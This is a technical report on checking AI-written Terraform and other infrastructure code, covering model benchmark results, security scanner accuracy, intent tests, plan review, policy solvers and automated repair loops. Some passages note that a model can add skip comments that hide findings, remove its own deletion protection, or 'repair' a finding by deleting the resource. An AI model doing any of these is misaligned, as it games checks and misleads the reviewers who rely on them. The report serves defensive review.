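| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
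| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 82.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 93.9% | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 7.1% (1 of 14) |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 75.9% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The GPT-5.4 figure for Trivy is 24 files out of either 141 or 146, since the paper gives both totals.

Valid code was often insecure. WizardCoder passed validation almost as often as Gemini, yet none of its files passed Checkov. Shaw also found no significant correlation between validity and findings per resource across the twelve configurations in GenIaC-SecBench (r = 0.158, p = 0.625). Validation rates there were far lower, at 27% to 35% for the leading models, because many scenarios asked for much larger systems. A validation rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a team's own requests.

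Vargas and colleagues sorted the validation failures into three kinds:

- **References that lead nowhere.** Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 mostly failed this way, by referring to resources that they had not declared. GPT-5.4 also wrote encryption keys and log groups that each depended on the other, which Terraform cannot create.
- **Outdated provider syntax.** Gemini, WizardCoder and Qwen put settings where older versions of the AWS provider expected them, such as versioning settings inside the bucket block.
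- **Broken syntax.** CodeLlama and Magicoder wrote text that Terraform could not read at all, sometimes with formatting marks from a chat reply left in the file.

The second kind complicates the earlier result that GPT-4o's errors were mostly invented settings and rarely outdated ones. The age of a model's training data relative to the provider release probably matters a lot.

Of the 413 plan failures, 346 occurred because the file declared an input variable without a value and the pipeline did not supply one. These failures are less serious than they look, because a person who reuses the file in several environments might leave the value out on purpose. The secure example in the prompt made these failures more common because it used such variables. GPT-5.4 had 52 fewer successful plans with the example than without it. A team can avoid most of these failures by giving Terraform a file of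 test values.

### Why Checkov and Trivy disagreed

At the third level, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's files passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. Of the 134 files, 31 passed both scanners, 93 passed only Trivy and 10 failed both.

The main reason is that the study set different pass marks for the two tools. A file failed Checkov if it broke any AWS rule, however minor, but failed Trivy only if it had a finding of medium severity or higher. Vargas and colleagues could not easily have used the same mark for both, since Checkov's severity ratings are available only to paying customers.

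Much of what Checkov caught was minor. The two most common failures in the study were buckets that didn't send event notifications (583) and buckets without a copy in another region (534). The third was private networks that didn't keep flow logs (229), which a security team would want after an attack.

Vargas and colleagues conclude that Checkov is stricter than Trivy because every file at the third level that passed Checkov also passed Trivy. That holds for their pass marks and scenarios, but only 36 files passed Checkov, and 31 of those came from one model. Dropping Trivy on that evidence would be risky.

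The security instructions made a large difference for the better models. Only 4 of Claude Opus 4's files passed Trivy when the prompt didn't mention security. With general guidelines 102 passed, and with the list of rules 124 did, so most of the improvement came from a few general sentences. GPT-5.4 rose from 2 to 51 with the general guidelines, then fell to 24 with the list of rules. Vargas and colleagues attribute the drop to encrypted log groups that GPT-5.4 added in response to the detailed prompt, because Trivy could not resolve their connections. If they are right, some of those files may be more secure than their Trivy results suggest.

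Detailed instructions also caused more files to fail validation. Gemini had 150 valid files in the comparison at the first level but only 106 at the third. The failed files were never scanned, so the pass rates leave out many attempts at encryption and network logging, where a mistake would matter most.

### Why "passes every check" is a harsh measure

A file that breaks one rule out of forty counts as a failure, just like a file that breaks thirty. If each check passes with probability $p$ and the $n$ checks are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

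$$P(\text{all pass}) = p^n$$

An author who gets each of $n = 40$ checks right with probability $p = 0.95$ would produce a fully clean file about 13% of the time, since $0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$.

People would also do badly on this measure. Verdet and colleagues found a 76.5% pass rate in AWS projects. At that rate, 7% of files would pass a set of ten independent checks, and about one in 45,000 would pass a set of forty.

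Real checks are not independent. One missing block can break several rules, and a file by a careful author tends to pass many, so the share of clean files is usually higher than the formula gives. But a single rule that nearly everyone ignores can push that share close to zero. If a scanner expects event notifications on every bucket and nobody sets them up, no file with a bucket will pass, even if it meets the other 39 rules.

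Claude Opus 4 could pass most individual rules and still produce only 23.1% clean files. If forty independent rules applied to each file, a 96.4% pass rate on each rule would give that result. WizardCoder, which produced no clean files, could have had one failure per file or twenty. Teams tracking a model's output should therefore record the number of failures at each severity as well as the share of clean files.

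### How accurate the scanners are

Published figures for scanner precision range from almost 0 to 1. Much of that variation comes from differences in how studies defined an error.

Kubernetes runs programs in containers across many servers, and its configuration files are called manifests. For *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) collected 79 security recommendations and wrote 241 manifests, each secure except for one deliberate violation. They then ran ten scanners on the manifests with default settings.

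They report coverage, the share of the 79 recommendations for which a scanner caught at least one violation, and F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If coverage stands in for recall, the formula also gives each scanner's approximate precision, which is in the last column.

| Scanner | Built-in Kubernetes rules | Coverage | F1 | Implied precision |
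|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54.4% | 0.705 | 1.0 |
| Trivy | 169 | 53.2% | 0.694 | 1.0 |
| Polaris | 44 | 51.9% | 0.589 | 0.7 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43.0% | 0.481 | 0.5 |
| Checkov | 113 | 38.0% | 0.550 | 1.0 |
| Kubesec | 22 | 24.1% | 0.388 | 1.0 |

Even the best scanner missed almost half of the recommendations. More rules did not guarantee better coverage, since Kubescape had the most and came fourth. All ten scanners were weak on permissions, where KICS did best with 12 of 26. The near-perfect precision overstates how precise the scanners are, because the manifests contained little else to flag.

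In *IntelliSA*, Mei and Fu (2026) compared their tool of the same name with older rule-based tools on 241 real Puppet, Ansible and Chef scripts. People had already labelled 213 weaknesses of nine kinds in these scripts, such as hard-coded secrets and unencrypted downloads. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Tool | Puppet | Ansible | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC (Puppet), SLAC (Ansible, Chef) | 0.28, 0.51 | 0.47, 0.55 | 0.37, 0.39 |
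| GLITCH | 0.42, 0.94 | 0.74, 0.98 | 0.60, 0.73 |
| IntelliSA | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.68 |

GLITCH finds most weaknesses but raises many false alarms. Its rule for hard-coded secrets flags any setting whose name contains a word such as "password" or "user" and whose value is plain text. In one Puppet file, it reported a secret because the variable `db_user` had the fallback value `ironic`, which is just a default username.

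IntelliSA runs GLITCH first and then uses a small language model to remove likely false alarms. On the Puppet scripts, the figures work out at 146 alerts from GLITCH, 61 of them real, and 65 from IntelliSA, 55 of them real. A reviewer using IntelliSA would read 75 fewer false alarms but miss six more real weaknesses. That is a good trade for a busy team, though perhaps not for a system that handles payments. All the tools would probably be less precise in everyday use than these figures suggest, because Mei and Fu left out the scripts with no known weakness, where every alert would have been false.

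Scanners did much worse on defects that people had found and repaired in real projects. For *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes*, Zhang, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected 719 such defects from 185 open-source repositories and ran eight tools on the files. No tool had an average precision above 0.28 or an average recall above 0.01. Checkov found about 2% of the 76 access-control defects, and the other seven tools found none. Kubesec did best on a group of eleven other security defects, with a recall of 0.39 but a precision of 0.02.

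These numbers understate how well the scanners perform. Zhang and colleagues counted an alert as false if it did not match a defect in their collection, so a correct warning about a weakness that nobody had repaired lowered a tool's precision. Many of the defects also had nothing to do with security. One example is a five-hour outage at Reddit in March 2023, caused by a configuration file that still used a label a newer version of Kubernetes had dropped. Security scanners do not look for such mistakes. The study is good evidence that a clean scan doesn't mean the configuration works.

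A scanner with one narrow job can be very accurate. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) tested tools that check the files GitHub uses to automate builds and deployments. In checking whether a file locks outside code to a specific version, a tool called pinny had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.87. On three broader kinds of weakness, the most balanced tool, scorecard, had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.60, and poutine had a recall of only 0.04.

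A team gets more from two scanners with different rules than from one, but it also has to read more findings. On the 1,196 files in GenIaC-SecBench, Shaw got 14,017 findings from Checkov, 14,033 from KICS and 10,753 from Trivy. The scanners may have found different problems even where their totals are similar.

### Choosing which rules block a change

A blocking rule stops a change until someone fixes the finding or grants an exception. At Sourcegraph, a failed Checkov rule should in most cases prevent a merge until an engineer resolves or skips it (*Checkov Terraform vulnerability scanning*). If every rule blocks, engineers spend their time on event notifications and soon start skipping findings without reading them.

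Scanners also disagree about severity, so what gets blocked by a rule against high or critical issues depends on the scanner. Krieger and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 10 and found gaps of at least 5 points for 20 issues. For a container whose main file system is not read-only, Kubesec's rating was 0.1 and kube-score's was 9.5. The conversion exaggerates some gaps, since "low" became 2 and "medium" became 6, but no conversion would reconcile "info" with "critical". The ratings for permission rules were closest, with an average gap of 2.6 points.

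A short list of specific rules, which the team chooses itself, is safer than a severity threshold. The list should depend on where the code will run. This is one possible starting point:

| Finding | Test account without real data | Production |
|---|---|---|
| SSH open to every address | Block | Block |
| Password or key in the file | Block | Block |
| Stored data not encrypted | Report | Block |
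| No access logs | Report | Block |
| No copy in another region | Off | Block if the recovery plan requires a copy |
| No event notifications | Off | Off |

A password in a file blocks the code even in a test account because the password stays in the repository's history. An open SSH port also blocks the code because an intruder can use a test server to attack other systems. Vargas and colleagues suggest that files that pass Trivy but fail Checkov may be acceptable outside production.

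Checkov can apply such a list directly:

```
checkov -d . --soft-fail --hard-fail-on CKV_AWS_24,CKV_AWS_41
```

Checkov's rule `CKV_AWS_24` prohibits SSH access from anywhere, and `CKV_AWS_41` prohibits AWS keys in the provider settings. A program reports success to the pipeline by returning exit code 0. According to Checkov's documentation, `--soft-fail` makes it return 0 whatever the scan finds, and `--hard-fail-on` overrides this for the rules passed to it. Findings from other rules still appear in the report.

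A new rule should at first report problems without blocking changes. After a few weeks, the team can count how many of its findings were real and decide whether it is accurate enough to block. If the rule blocked changes with GLITCH's precision on Puppet, 58 of every 100 alerts would stop someone's work over a false positive.

Some findings are correct but acceptable, and those need a written exception. Checkov reads exceptions from a comment inside the resource:

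```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  # checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_144:Can be rebuilt from source. Owner: finance-data. Review: 2027-01-15
  bucket = "example-quarterly-reports"
}
```

The comment applies to one rule and one resource, and it gives a reason, an owner and a review date. Checkov doesn't check the date, so someone has to write a script to find expired ones. Turning the rule off for the whole project with `--skip-check` is quicker, but it also hides the same problem in later buckets, which may hold data that nobody can rebuild. A model can also write skip comments, so reviewers should read every new one.

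### When a file the scanner could not read looks clean

A scanner that cannot read a file has no findings to report for it. An old report about Checkov, which Lightrun's *Option to display parsing errors* reproduces, shows the result for a project that Terraform itself accepted:

```
Passed checks: 0, Failed checks: 0, Skipped checks: 0, Parsing errors: 1
```

A file that Checkov cannot parse will look clean to anyone who looks only at the number of failed checks. A pipeline that relies on the exit code may also pass the file. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bridgecrewio/checkov issues and pull requests* lists a request for an option to make Checkov fail on parsing errors, which the project later closed with the label "stale". A Trivy user described a similar problem on GitHub. Trivy hit an error after two of about ten directories and stopped, but it still returned 0, so the pipeline treated the job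 as successful.

Terraform files can load modules, which are reusable groups of resources, from other repositories. If a scanner cannot download a module, it does not check the resources declared there. Malgregator's *Lessons from Using Checkov Scanner on a Large Monorepo* reports that in December 2025 Checkov printed warnings because it could not download modules whose version was given as a shortened commit identifier.

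Even a careful researcher can miss a scanning fault when it produces no error message and the numbers look reasonable. Shaw found several such faults while building GenIaC-SecBench. A text-encoding problem stopped the scan for one entire model configuration. Another fault discarded one scanner's reports whenever the configuration's name contained a full stop. A third turned one scanner's findings into zeros for ten of the twelve configurations. Scenarios with no file were also counted as having no vulnerabilities.

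Shaw's remedy was to compare the scanner's totals with the files themselves. For Terraform code and Checkov, a basic version takes two commands:

```
checkov -d . --framework terraform --soft-fail -o json > report.json
jq -e '.summary.parsing_errors == 0 and (.summary.passed + .summary.failed) > 0' report.json
```

Here `jq`, a small program that reads JSON, makes the pipeline fail if Checkov could not parse a file or ran no checks at all. This will not catch a directory that Checkov skipped while scanning the rest, so the pipeline should also list the files that declare resources and confirm that each one appears in the report. A person should review any file that has resources but no passed or failed checks, because the scanner may have no rules for those resources.

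It also helps to keep a small test file with a known violation, such as SSH open to every address, and scan it in every run with the same settings. If the scanner doesn't flag that file, the pipeline should discard the other results and stop.

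## Checking that the configuration does what was asked

Suppose a finance team gives a model this request: "Create an encrypted, versioned bucket with access logs for the quarterly reports. Our auditors, AWS account 111122223333, need to read the files." The model answers with five resources:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-quarterly-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_server_side_encryption_configuration" "reports" {
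  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  rule {
    apply_server_side_encryption_by_default {
      sse_algorithm = "AES256"
    }
  }
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_logging" "reports" {
  bucket        = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  target_bucket = "example-access-logs"
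  target_prefix = "reports/"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect    = "Allow"
      Principal = { AWS = "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:root" }
      Action    = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource  = "arn:aws:s3:::example-quarterly-reports/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

A colleague scans the file with four Checkov rules:

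```
checkov -d . --check CKV_AWS_18,CKV_AWS_19,CKV_AWS_21,CKV_AWS_70
```

These rules require access logs, encryption, versioning, and a policy that doesn't give everyone access. The file passes all four. But account 444455556666 belongs to a contractor who left last year, not to the auditors. The model copied the number from an older file. As a result, the contractor's administrator can let anyone in that account read the reports, and the auditors can't read them.

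A fixed scanner rule can't catch this, because one account number is as valid as the other. A check for public access won't catch it either. AWS (2024) added such a check to IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for reviewing permissions, and teams can run it before deployment. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS calls a policy public only if it grants access beyond a small set of trusted entities, such as named accounts, networks or users. A policy that names one wrong account is not public by that definition.

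The check that reveals the fault is a test that compares the readers in the policy with the readers the finance team wanted.

### Writing the request as tests on the plan

An intent test is a policy rule for one request. It uses the same tools as the organisation-wide SSH rule in the previous section, but its conditions come from the request. To write one, a person goes through the request phrase by phrase and decides what each phrase should look like in the plan.

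| Part of the request | What the plan must contain |
|---|---|
| A bucket for the reports | One new bucket |
| Encrypted | An encryption setting for that bucket |
| Versioned | A versioning setting with the status `Enabled` |
| Access logs | A logging setting that points to the company's log bucket |
| The auditors can read the files | A policy that allows account 111122223333 to use `s3:GetObject` |
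| Not in the request | No access for any other account |

The last row matters most here, and the finance team never wrote it down. People rarely mention that nobody else should have access, because they take it for granted. This Rego rule adds the missing condition:

```
package reports.intent
import rego.v1

expected := {"arn:aws:iam::111122223333:root"}

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
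  rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_policy"
  policy := json.unmarshal(rc.change.after.policy)
  some statement in policy.Statement
  statement.Effect == "Allow"
  not statement.Principal.AWS in expected
  msg := sprintf("%v has an unexpected grant: %v", [rc.address, statement])
}
```

The rule parses each bucket policy and rejects any Allow statement that names anyone other than the auditors, so the contractor's account triggers it.

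The same rule would pass a plan with no bucket policy, or no bucket, because it only prohibits things. The other rows of the table therefore need rules that fail when something is missing.

Like the SSH rule, this one misses values that the plan doesn't yet contain. Many authors would write the `Resource` line with a reference to `aws_s3_bucket.reports.arn`, the bucket's full identifier, which AWS supplies only when it creates the bucket. Until then Terraform can't complete the policy text, so the plan shows the whole policy as "known after apply", including the account number. The rule above then has nothing to unpack and produces no message. A second rule closes the gap:

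```
deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_policy"
  rc.change.after_unknown.policy == true
  msg := sprintf("%v: policy unknown until apply", [rc.address])
}
```

It stops the pipeline whenever the policy is unreadable, even if the policy is correct. The author can avoid the false alarm by building the identifier from the bucket's name, as the example does.

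Whoever writes the tests should do so before looking at the model's code, and should get facts such as account numbers from the requester. If the model writes both the code and the test from the same old file, it may put the contractor's number in both.

### What IaC-Eval measures

In *IaC-Eval*, Kon, Liu and colleagues wrote an intent test in Rego for each of the benchmark's 458 requests. Their pipeline makes a Terraform plan from the model's code and runs the matching test on that plan, without deploying anything. The tests average 37.5 lines, and the longest has 205.

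Each test lists the acceptable resources and how they must connect, the optional settings that the request makes necessary, and the permitted values for settings that are always required. For example, one request specifies a connection timeout for a database proxy, which is a service that shares connections to a database. Terraform doesn't require a timeout, but the test does, and it accepts values from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. Another phrase calls for daily backups, and the test accepts any file that sets a backup window.

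This is slow work. The dataset took 1,720 hours to compile, or nearly four hours per request, although that includes writing the requests and sample solutions. Kon and colleagues point out that many tests can serve as templates for later ones. A team probably doesn't have time to write a full test for every small change, but it could keep a few tests for its most sensitive data and reuse them.

GPT-4, the best model in the original study, passed 19.36% of the tests at the first attempt. Newer models do much better. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.90% for GPT-5 with access to documentation, and 74.02% for a system that splits the work among several model-driven roles with validators in the loop.

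Some IaC-Eval scores, however, do not measure intent. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) checked only syntax on this benchmark, and reports that Claude 3.5 scored 79.7% at the first attempt and 100% within seven attempts. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) notes that in the 2025 study's main experiments, programs matched the user's intent far less often than they deployed.

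*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) has the most informative recent results. Jouini updated 186 of the tasks for current versions of Terraform and the AWS provider, corrected some faulty tests, and recorded where each file failed. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts of these failures.

| Model | Failed validation | Failed the plan | Failed the intent test | Passed everything | Share of valid plans that failed the intent test |
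|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 | 19.4% |

GPT-5.4 passed about 50% more tasks than GPT-4o, but among files with a valid plan, both models failed the intent test about one time in five. GPT-5.4 may still understand requests better, because it reached the intent test on many tasks where GPT-4o had failed to produce a valid plan, and those tasks were probably harder. Even so, the result is a reason to keep checking intent as carefully as before when a newer model's code starts to plan cleanly.

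Some of those failures came from flaws in the tests. In a separate experiment, Jouini gave GPT-4o the error messages and up to three more attempts, after which 14 files still failed the intent test. He then showed the model the text of each test, and 11 of the 14 tasks passed. The tests for those 11 had all required particular names that the request never mentioned, such as a bucket labelled "example". Of the other three tests, two contradicted themselves and one checked the wrong place in the plan. So none of the 14 failures is good evidence that the model misunderstood the request.

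The original benchmark is strict in the same way, since its tests reject anything they don't list. Jouini also had to correct tests that rejected good files because a value was unknown until the configuration was applied. In the bucket example, an unknown value has the opposite effect and makes the test pass a bad file.

The benchmark is lenient on permissions. If a request needs an access role, the test confirms that the role exists and that its policy isn't empty, but Kon and colleagues chose not to check what the policy contains. A program that allows `s3:*` on every bucket in the account could therefore count as correct. Readers can learn a good deal from the scores about whether models build the right things, but very little about who can use them.

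Tests can only check requirements that someone thought to specify. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute 47.6% of GPT-4o's intent errors to contextual reasoning, the largest single cause. Such errors are hard to foresee because each setting may be reasonable on its own but wrong for the particular system. Asking another model to judge whether the configuration suits the system takes less work than writing tests, but it adds that model's own errors.

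### Comparing the plan with what already exists

Intent tests work best for new infrastructure. When a model edits running infrastructure, the larger danger is often accidental changes, which reviewers can look for in the plan.

Imagine that a scanner flags an existing database because its stored data isn't encrypted. A model fixes the finding by adding one line, `storage_encrypted = true`. The new file passes validation and the scanner. The plan, shortened here, contains this:

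```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform can't turn on encryption for this existing database, so its plan is to destroy the database and create an empty, encrypted one with otherwise the same settings. The company would lose its orders unless it had a backup or a final snapshot. A scanner that reads only the files reports an improvement because it can't detect the danger, which comes from the difference between the new file and the live system.

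It helps to read a plan in order of how much damage each change could do.

1. **Destroyed and replaced resources.** In the text of the plan, `-` marks a deletion and `-/+` marks a replacement. Databases, storage, encryption keys and network addresses deserve the most attention, because recreating them may not bring back what they held or what depended on them.
2. **New permissions.** These include role policies, bucket policies, security group rules, and trust policies, which control who may take on a role. The reviewer should look at the old and new text side by side.
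3. **Everything else.** The main question here is whether the change belongs to the request. If someone asked for a longer timeout and the plan also changes a network route, the model has done something extra.

A program can do the first part reliably. This command reads the plan in JSON form and lists every resource that Terraform would delete, including those it would replace:

```
jq -r '.resource_changes[] |
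  select(.change.actions | index("delete")) | .address' review.json
```

If the list isn't empty, the pipeline can require approval from a named person. Terraform also has a setting, `prevent_destroy`, that makes the plan fail if it would destroy a protected resource. But the setting is in the same file that the model edits, and if the model removes the whole resource block, it also removes the protection. Deletion protection in the cloud account is safer, as long as the model's credentials don't let it turn this off.

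Models that rewrite whole files can also cause deletions by renaming resources. Terraform keeps a record, called the state, that connects each name in the code to a real resource. If the model changes the label `orders` to `orders_db`, Terraform plans to destroy the old database and create a new one. A `moved` block in the code records that both names refer to the same resource. A reviewer who sees a deletion and a creation of the same type should first check for a rename.

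The comparison is reliable only if the state is accurate. If the pipeline loads an empty or outdated state, Terraform may treat existing resources as missing and propose to create a second copy of everything. If a request to change one setting produces forty additions, that is a strong sign that the plan is using the wrong state.

Producing a plan can be difficult outside the team's own environment. *TerraProbe* compared plans before and after model-written repairs, using made-up credentials and no contact with the cloud. With repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the comparison worked for 23 of 28 small test modules but only 14 of 68 modules from real projects, rising to 45 when the researchers supplied extra scaffolding. A team that plans against its own account should do better, but a reviewer who has only the files may have no plan to read.

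A correct plan can still fail during the apply. Qiu, Kon and colleagues write in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* that code can pass Terraform's checks and still fail at deployment, because those checks don't cover all of the cloud provider's requirements. An apply that fails halfway may leave some resources changed and others not.

Terraform's own handling of updates can also be faulty. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Updates with LLM Agents*, present TerraFault, which uses a language model to search for bugs that appear when someone adds or removes resources in an existing system. They argue that developers of these tools test first deployments thoroughly but updates much less, because there are so many possible combinations. The prototype found bugs even in simple updates. Agyekum and Santos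 (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, describe TerraFault's method as comparing plans. TerraFault tests the platform, though, so a team can't use it to check whether its own change is safe.

One easy precaution is to run a second Terraform plan right after the apply. It should list no changes. If it does list any, the apply was incomplete, somebody changed the system by hand in the meantime, or Terraform and the cloud provider have different values for a setting.

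### Asking a solver what a policy newly allows

Access policies are hard to compare by eye, because two policies that look different can allow the same things, and one extra character can grant much more access. Automated reasoning checks mathematically whether the new policy allows any request that the old one doesn't.

A request $r$ consists of who is asking, which action they want, which resource they want it on, and details such as the network they come from. Taken by itself, a policy $P$ allows a request if at least one of its Allow statements matches and none of its Deny statements does:

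$$P(r) = \Big(\bigvee_i \text{Allow}_i(r)\Big) \land \lnot\Big(\bigvee_j \text{Deny}_j(r)\Big)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". The checker also needs a reference policy, which describes the access that the owner accepts. The new policy grants extra access if

$$\exists r:\; P_{\text{new}}(r) \land \lnot P_{\text{ref}}(r)$$

that is, if there is some request that the new policy allows and the reference policy doesn't. A solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists.

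For the reports bucket, the reference policy comes from the finance team's request. Let $A$ be the auditors' account and $C$ the contractor's. Both policies concern reading files in the same bucket, so the only difference is in the account:

$$P_{\text{ref}}(r) = (\text{account} = A) \land (\text{action} = \text{GetObject}) \land (\text{file is in the bucket})$$

$$P_{\text{new}}(r) = (\text{account} = C) \land (\text{action} = \text{GetObject}) \land (\text{file is in the bucket})$$

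The solver looks for values that make $P_{\text{new}}$ true and $P_{\text{ref}}$ false. Account $C$, the action GetObject and the file `q3.pdf` satisfy both conditions because $C$ is not $A$. The answer is therefore yes, and the example request shows the fault, which is that the contractor can read `q3.pdf`.

If the model had written the auditors' number, the solver would have to find an account that both is and isn't $A$. That is impossible, so it would report that the policy grants nothing new. The result covers every account and every file, including files that nobody has uploaded yet.

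Asking the question this way finds access that the new policy adds, but doesn't reveal that the auditors have lost theirs. Swapping the two policies in the formula finds lost access. If neither order produces a request, the policies allow exactly the same things.

This is better than reading because a reviewer might overlook what a wildcard allows. Suppose a later edit restores the auditors' account but changes the action from `s3:GetObject` to `s3:GetObject*`. The new action also covers `s3:GetObjectVersion`, which lets the auditors read old versions of a file. In a versioned bucket, that can include a draft that the finance team has since overwritten or deleted. The solver would return a request for an old version as its example.

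AWS built this kind of analysis into a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* how it translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. According to All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), those conditions can involve text patterns, dates and IP addresses, so Zelkova can reach conclusions about all requests instead of looking for known bad patterns. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, as Backes and colleagues note, so no known method is fast for every possible policy.

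Teams can use the comparison without writing any formulas. AWS's *AccessAnalyzer / Client / check_no_new_access* describes a call that takes a new policy and an existing one. It accepts identity policies, which belong to a user or role, and resource policies, which belong to something like a bucket:

```
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
  --policy-type RESOURCE_POLICY \
  --existing-policy-document file://reference.json \
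  --new-policy-document file://new.json
```

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to run the checks in a build pipeline to stop a policy with unwanted permissions before it is applied. The pipeline can extract each policy from the plan as JSON if the plan contains the full text. In AWS's demonstration, someone adds S3 access to a policy written for a different service, and the check reports new access. AWS charges for each check.

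A passing result proves only that the new policy allows no access beyond what the reference allows. If the team uses last year's policy as the reference and that policy already names the contractor, the solver will correctly report no new access. Similarly, if the reference allows every account in the company to read the bucket, a new policy can open the reports to every department without triggering the check.

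Many teams have no reference policy. AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes a method that doesn't need one, on the grounds that few customers have the skills to specify security properties formally. IAM Access Analyzer works out what access the existing policies grant, and the owner then identifies which of it is intended. For the reports bucket, the owner would see that account 444455556666 can read the files and would only need to recognise that it shouldn't. This is easier than writing a specification, but it relies on the owner checking the account number rather than simply approving a long list.

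### Permissions that come from several resources together

AWS's comparison checks one new policy against one reference per call. But access often depends on several policies, and a team can approve each of them for good reasons without noticing what they allow together.

Say the company has a role called `support-tools`. In March the support team changes the role's trust policy so that the contractor's account can use it to answer tickets. The check flags new access, and a reviewer approves it because the role can only read tickets. In June a model gives the same role permission to read the reports bucket, because a support engineer needs one file. The check again flags new access, and a different reviewer approves it because `support-tools` sounds like an internal role.

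The contractor can now read the reports. Neither reviewer saw a change that says so, and the bucket's own policy hasn't changed. With $T$ for the trust policy and $P_{\text{role}}$ for the role's permissions, the access exists when both are true:

$$\text{the contractor can read the reports} \iff T(C) \land P_{\text{role}}(\text{GetObject, reports})$$

This is a simplified version, since a Deny in the bucket policy, a limit on the role or an organisation-wide restriction could still block the request. An encryption key with its own policy adds another condition. A plan may not contain all of these, because other teams often manage the roles, keys and organisation-wide restrictions in separate repositories.

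A team can instead write down what must never happen and use a solver to check whether the configuration allows it. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a software company that does this outside AWS's own tools. Stedi has to prove that none of its employees' accounts or identities can reach customer data. Its system translates AWS policies into formulas for Z3, a solver from Microsoft. The rule stays the same when the policies change, so reviewers don't have to remember earlier approvals. For the reports bucket, the equivalent rule would be that no account other than the auditors' can read the files, directly or through a role.

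Building such a system takes a lot of work, but a smaller team can get part of the benefit by listing, for each sensitive bucket, every role that can read its files and every account that can use those roles. Any plan that affects one of those roles, or adds a role to the list, then goes to the person responsible for the data. With this list, the finance team would have seen the contractor's account next to `support-tools` in June.

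It can also test the access with real requests. In a test environment with the same policies, a script tries to read a file as the auditors, which should work. It then tries from an outside account, both directly and through each role that the account can use, and these attempts should fail. AWS applies all the relevant policies to a real request, including those that nobody thought to put in a formula. The script covers only the requests its author wrote into it, so it would have caught the contractor's access only if the author had thought to try `support-tools`.

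## Sending findings back to the model for repair

In a repair loop, the model writes a first version, a program validates and scans it, and the pipeline sends any errors back to the model in a new request for another version. This continues until the code passes or the pipeline reaches its limit. Models often rewrite the whole file to fix one fault, so a repair to one resource can damage another.

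A repair can also miss its target. Chauhan describes what happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a launch configuration with an unencrypted disk. The model changed a different setting:

```
associate_public_ip_address = false
```

New servers would no longer get a public address, which looks like a security improvement, but their disks would still be unencrypted. A second scan reported the missing encryption again. The next request included that result, and the model added the encryption setting.

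### How much a second attempt helps

Chauhan tested three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) on 70 faulty files from Checkov's own test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. A repair counted as successful if Checkov could still read the file, the target rule no longer failed, and no other rule had started to fail. With one attempt, the models repaired 32% to 50% of the files. With up to two retries, each including the scan results, they repaired 68% to 92%. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, did better with retries than the strongest commercial model without them, at one-twelfth the cost per successful repair.

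Some of that gain may come from having three attempts instead of one. The experiment never gave a model three attempts without the scan results, so it can't separate the effect of the extra attempts from the effect of the feedback. Checkov supplied both the feedback and the score, so the figures measure how well models can pass Checkov's checks.

The scoring compares rule names for the whole file. If a file has two buckets and one already fails the encryption rule, a repair can remove encryption from the other bucket without counting as a new failure. Deleting a faulty resource can also count as a successful repair, because the finding disappears with the resource.

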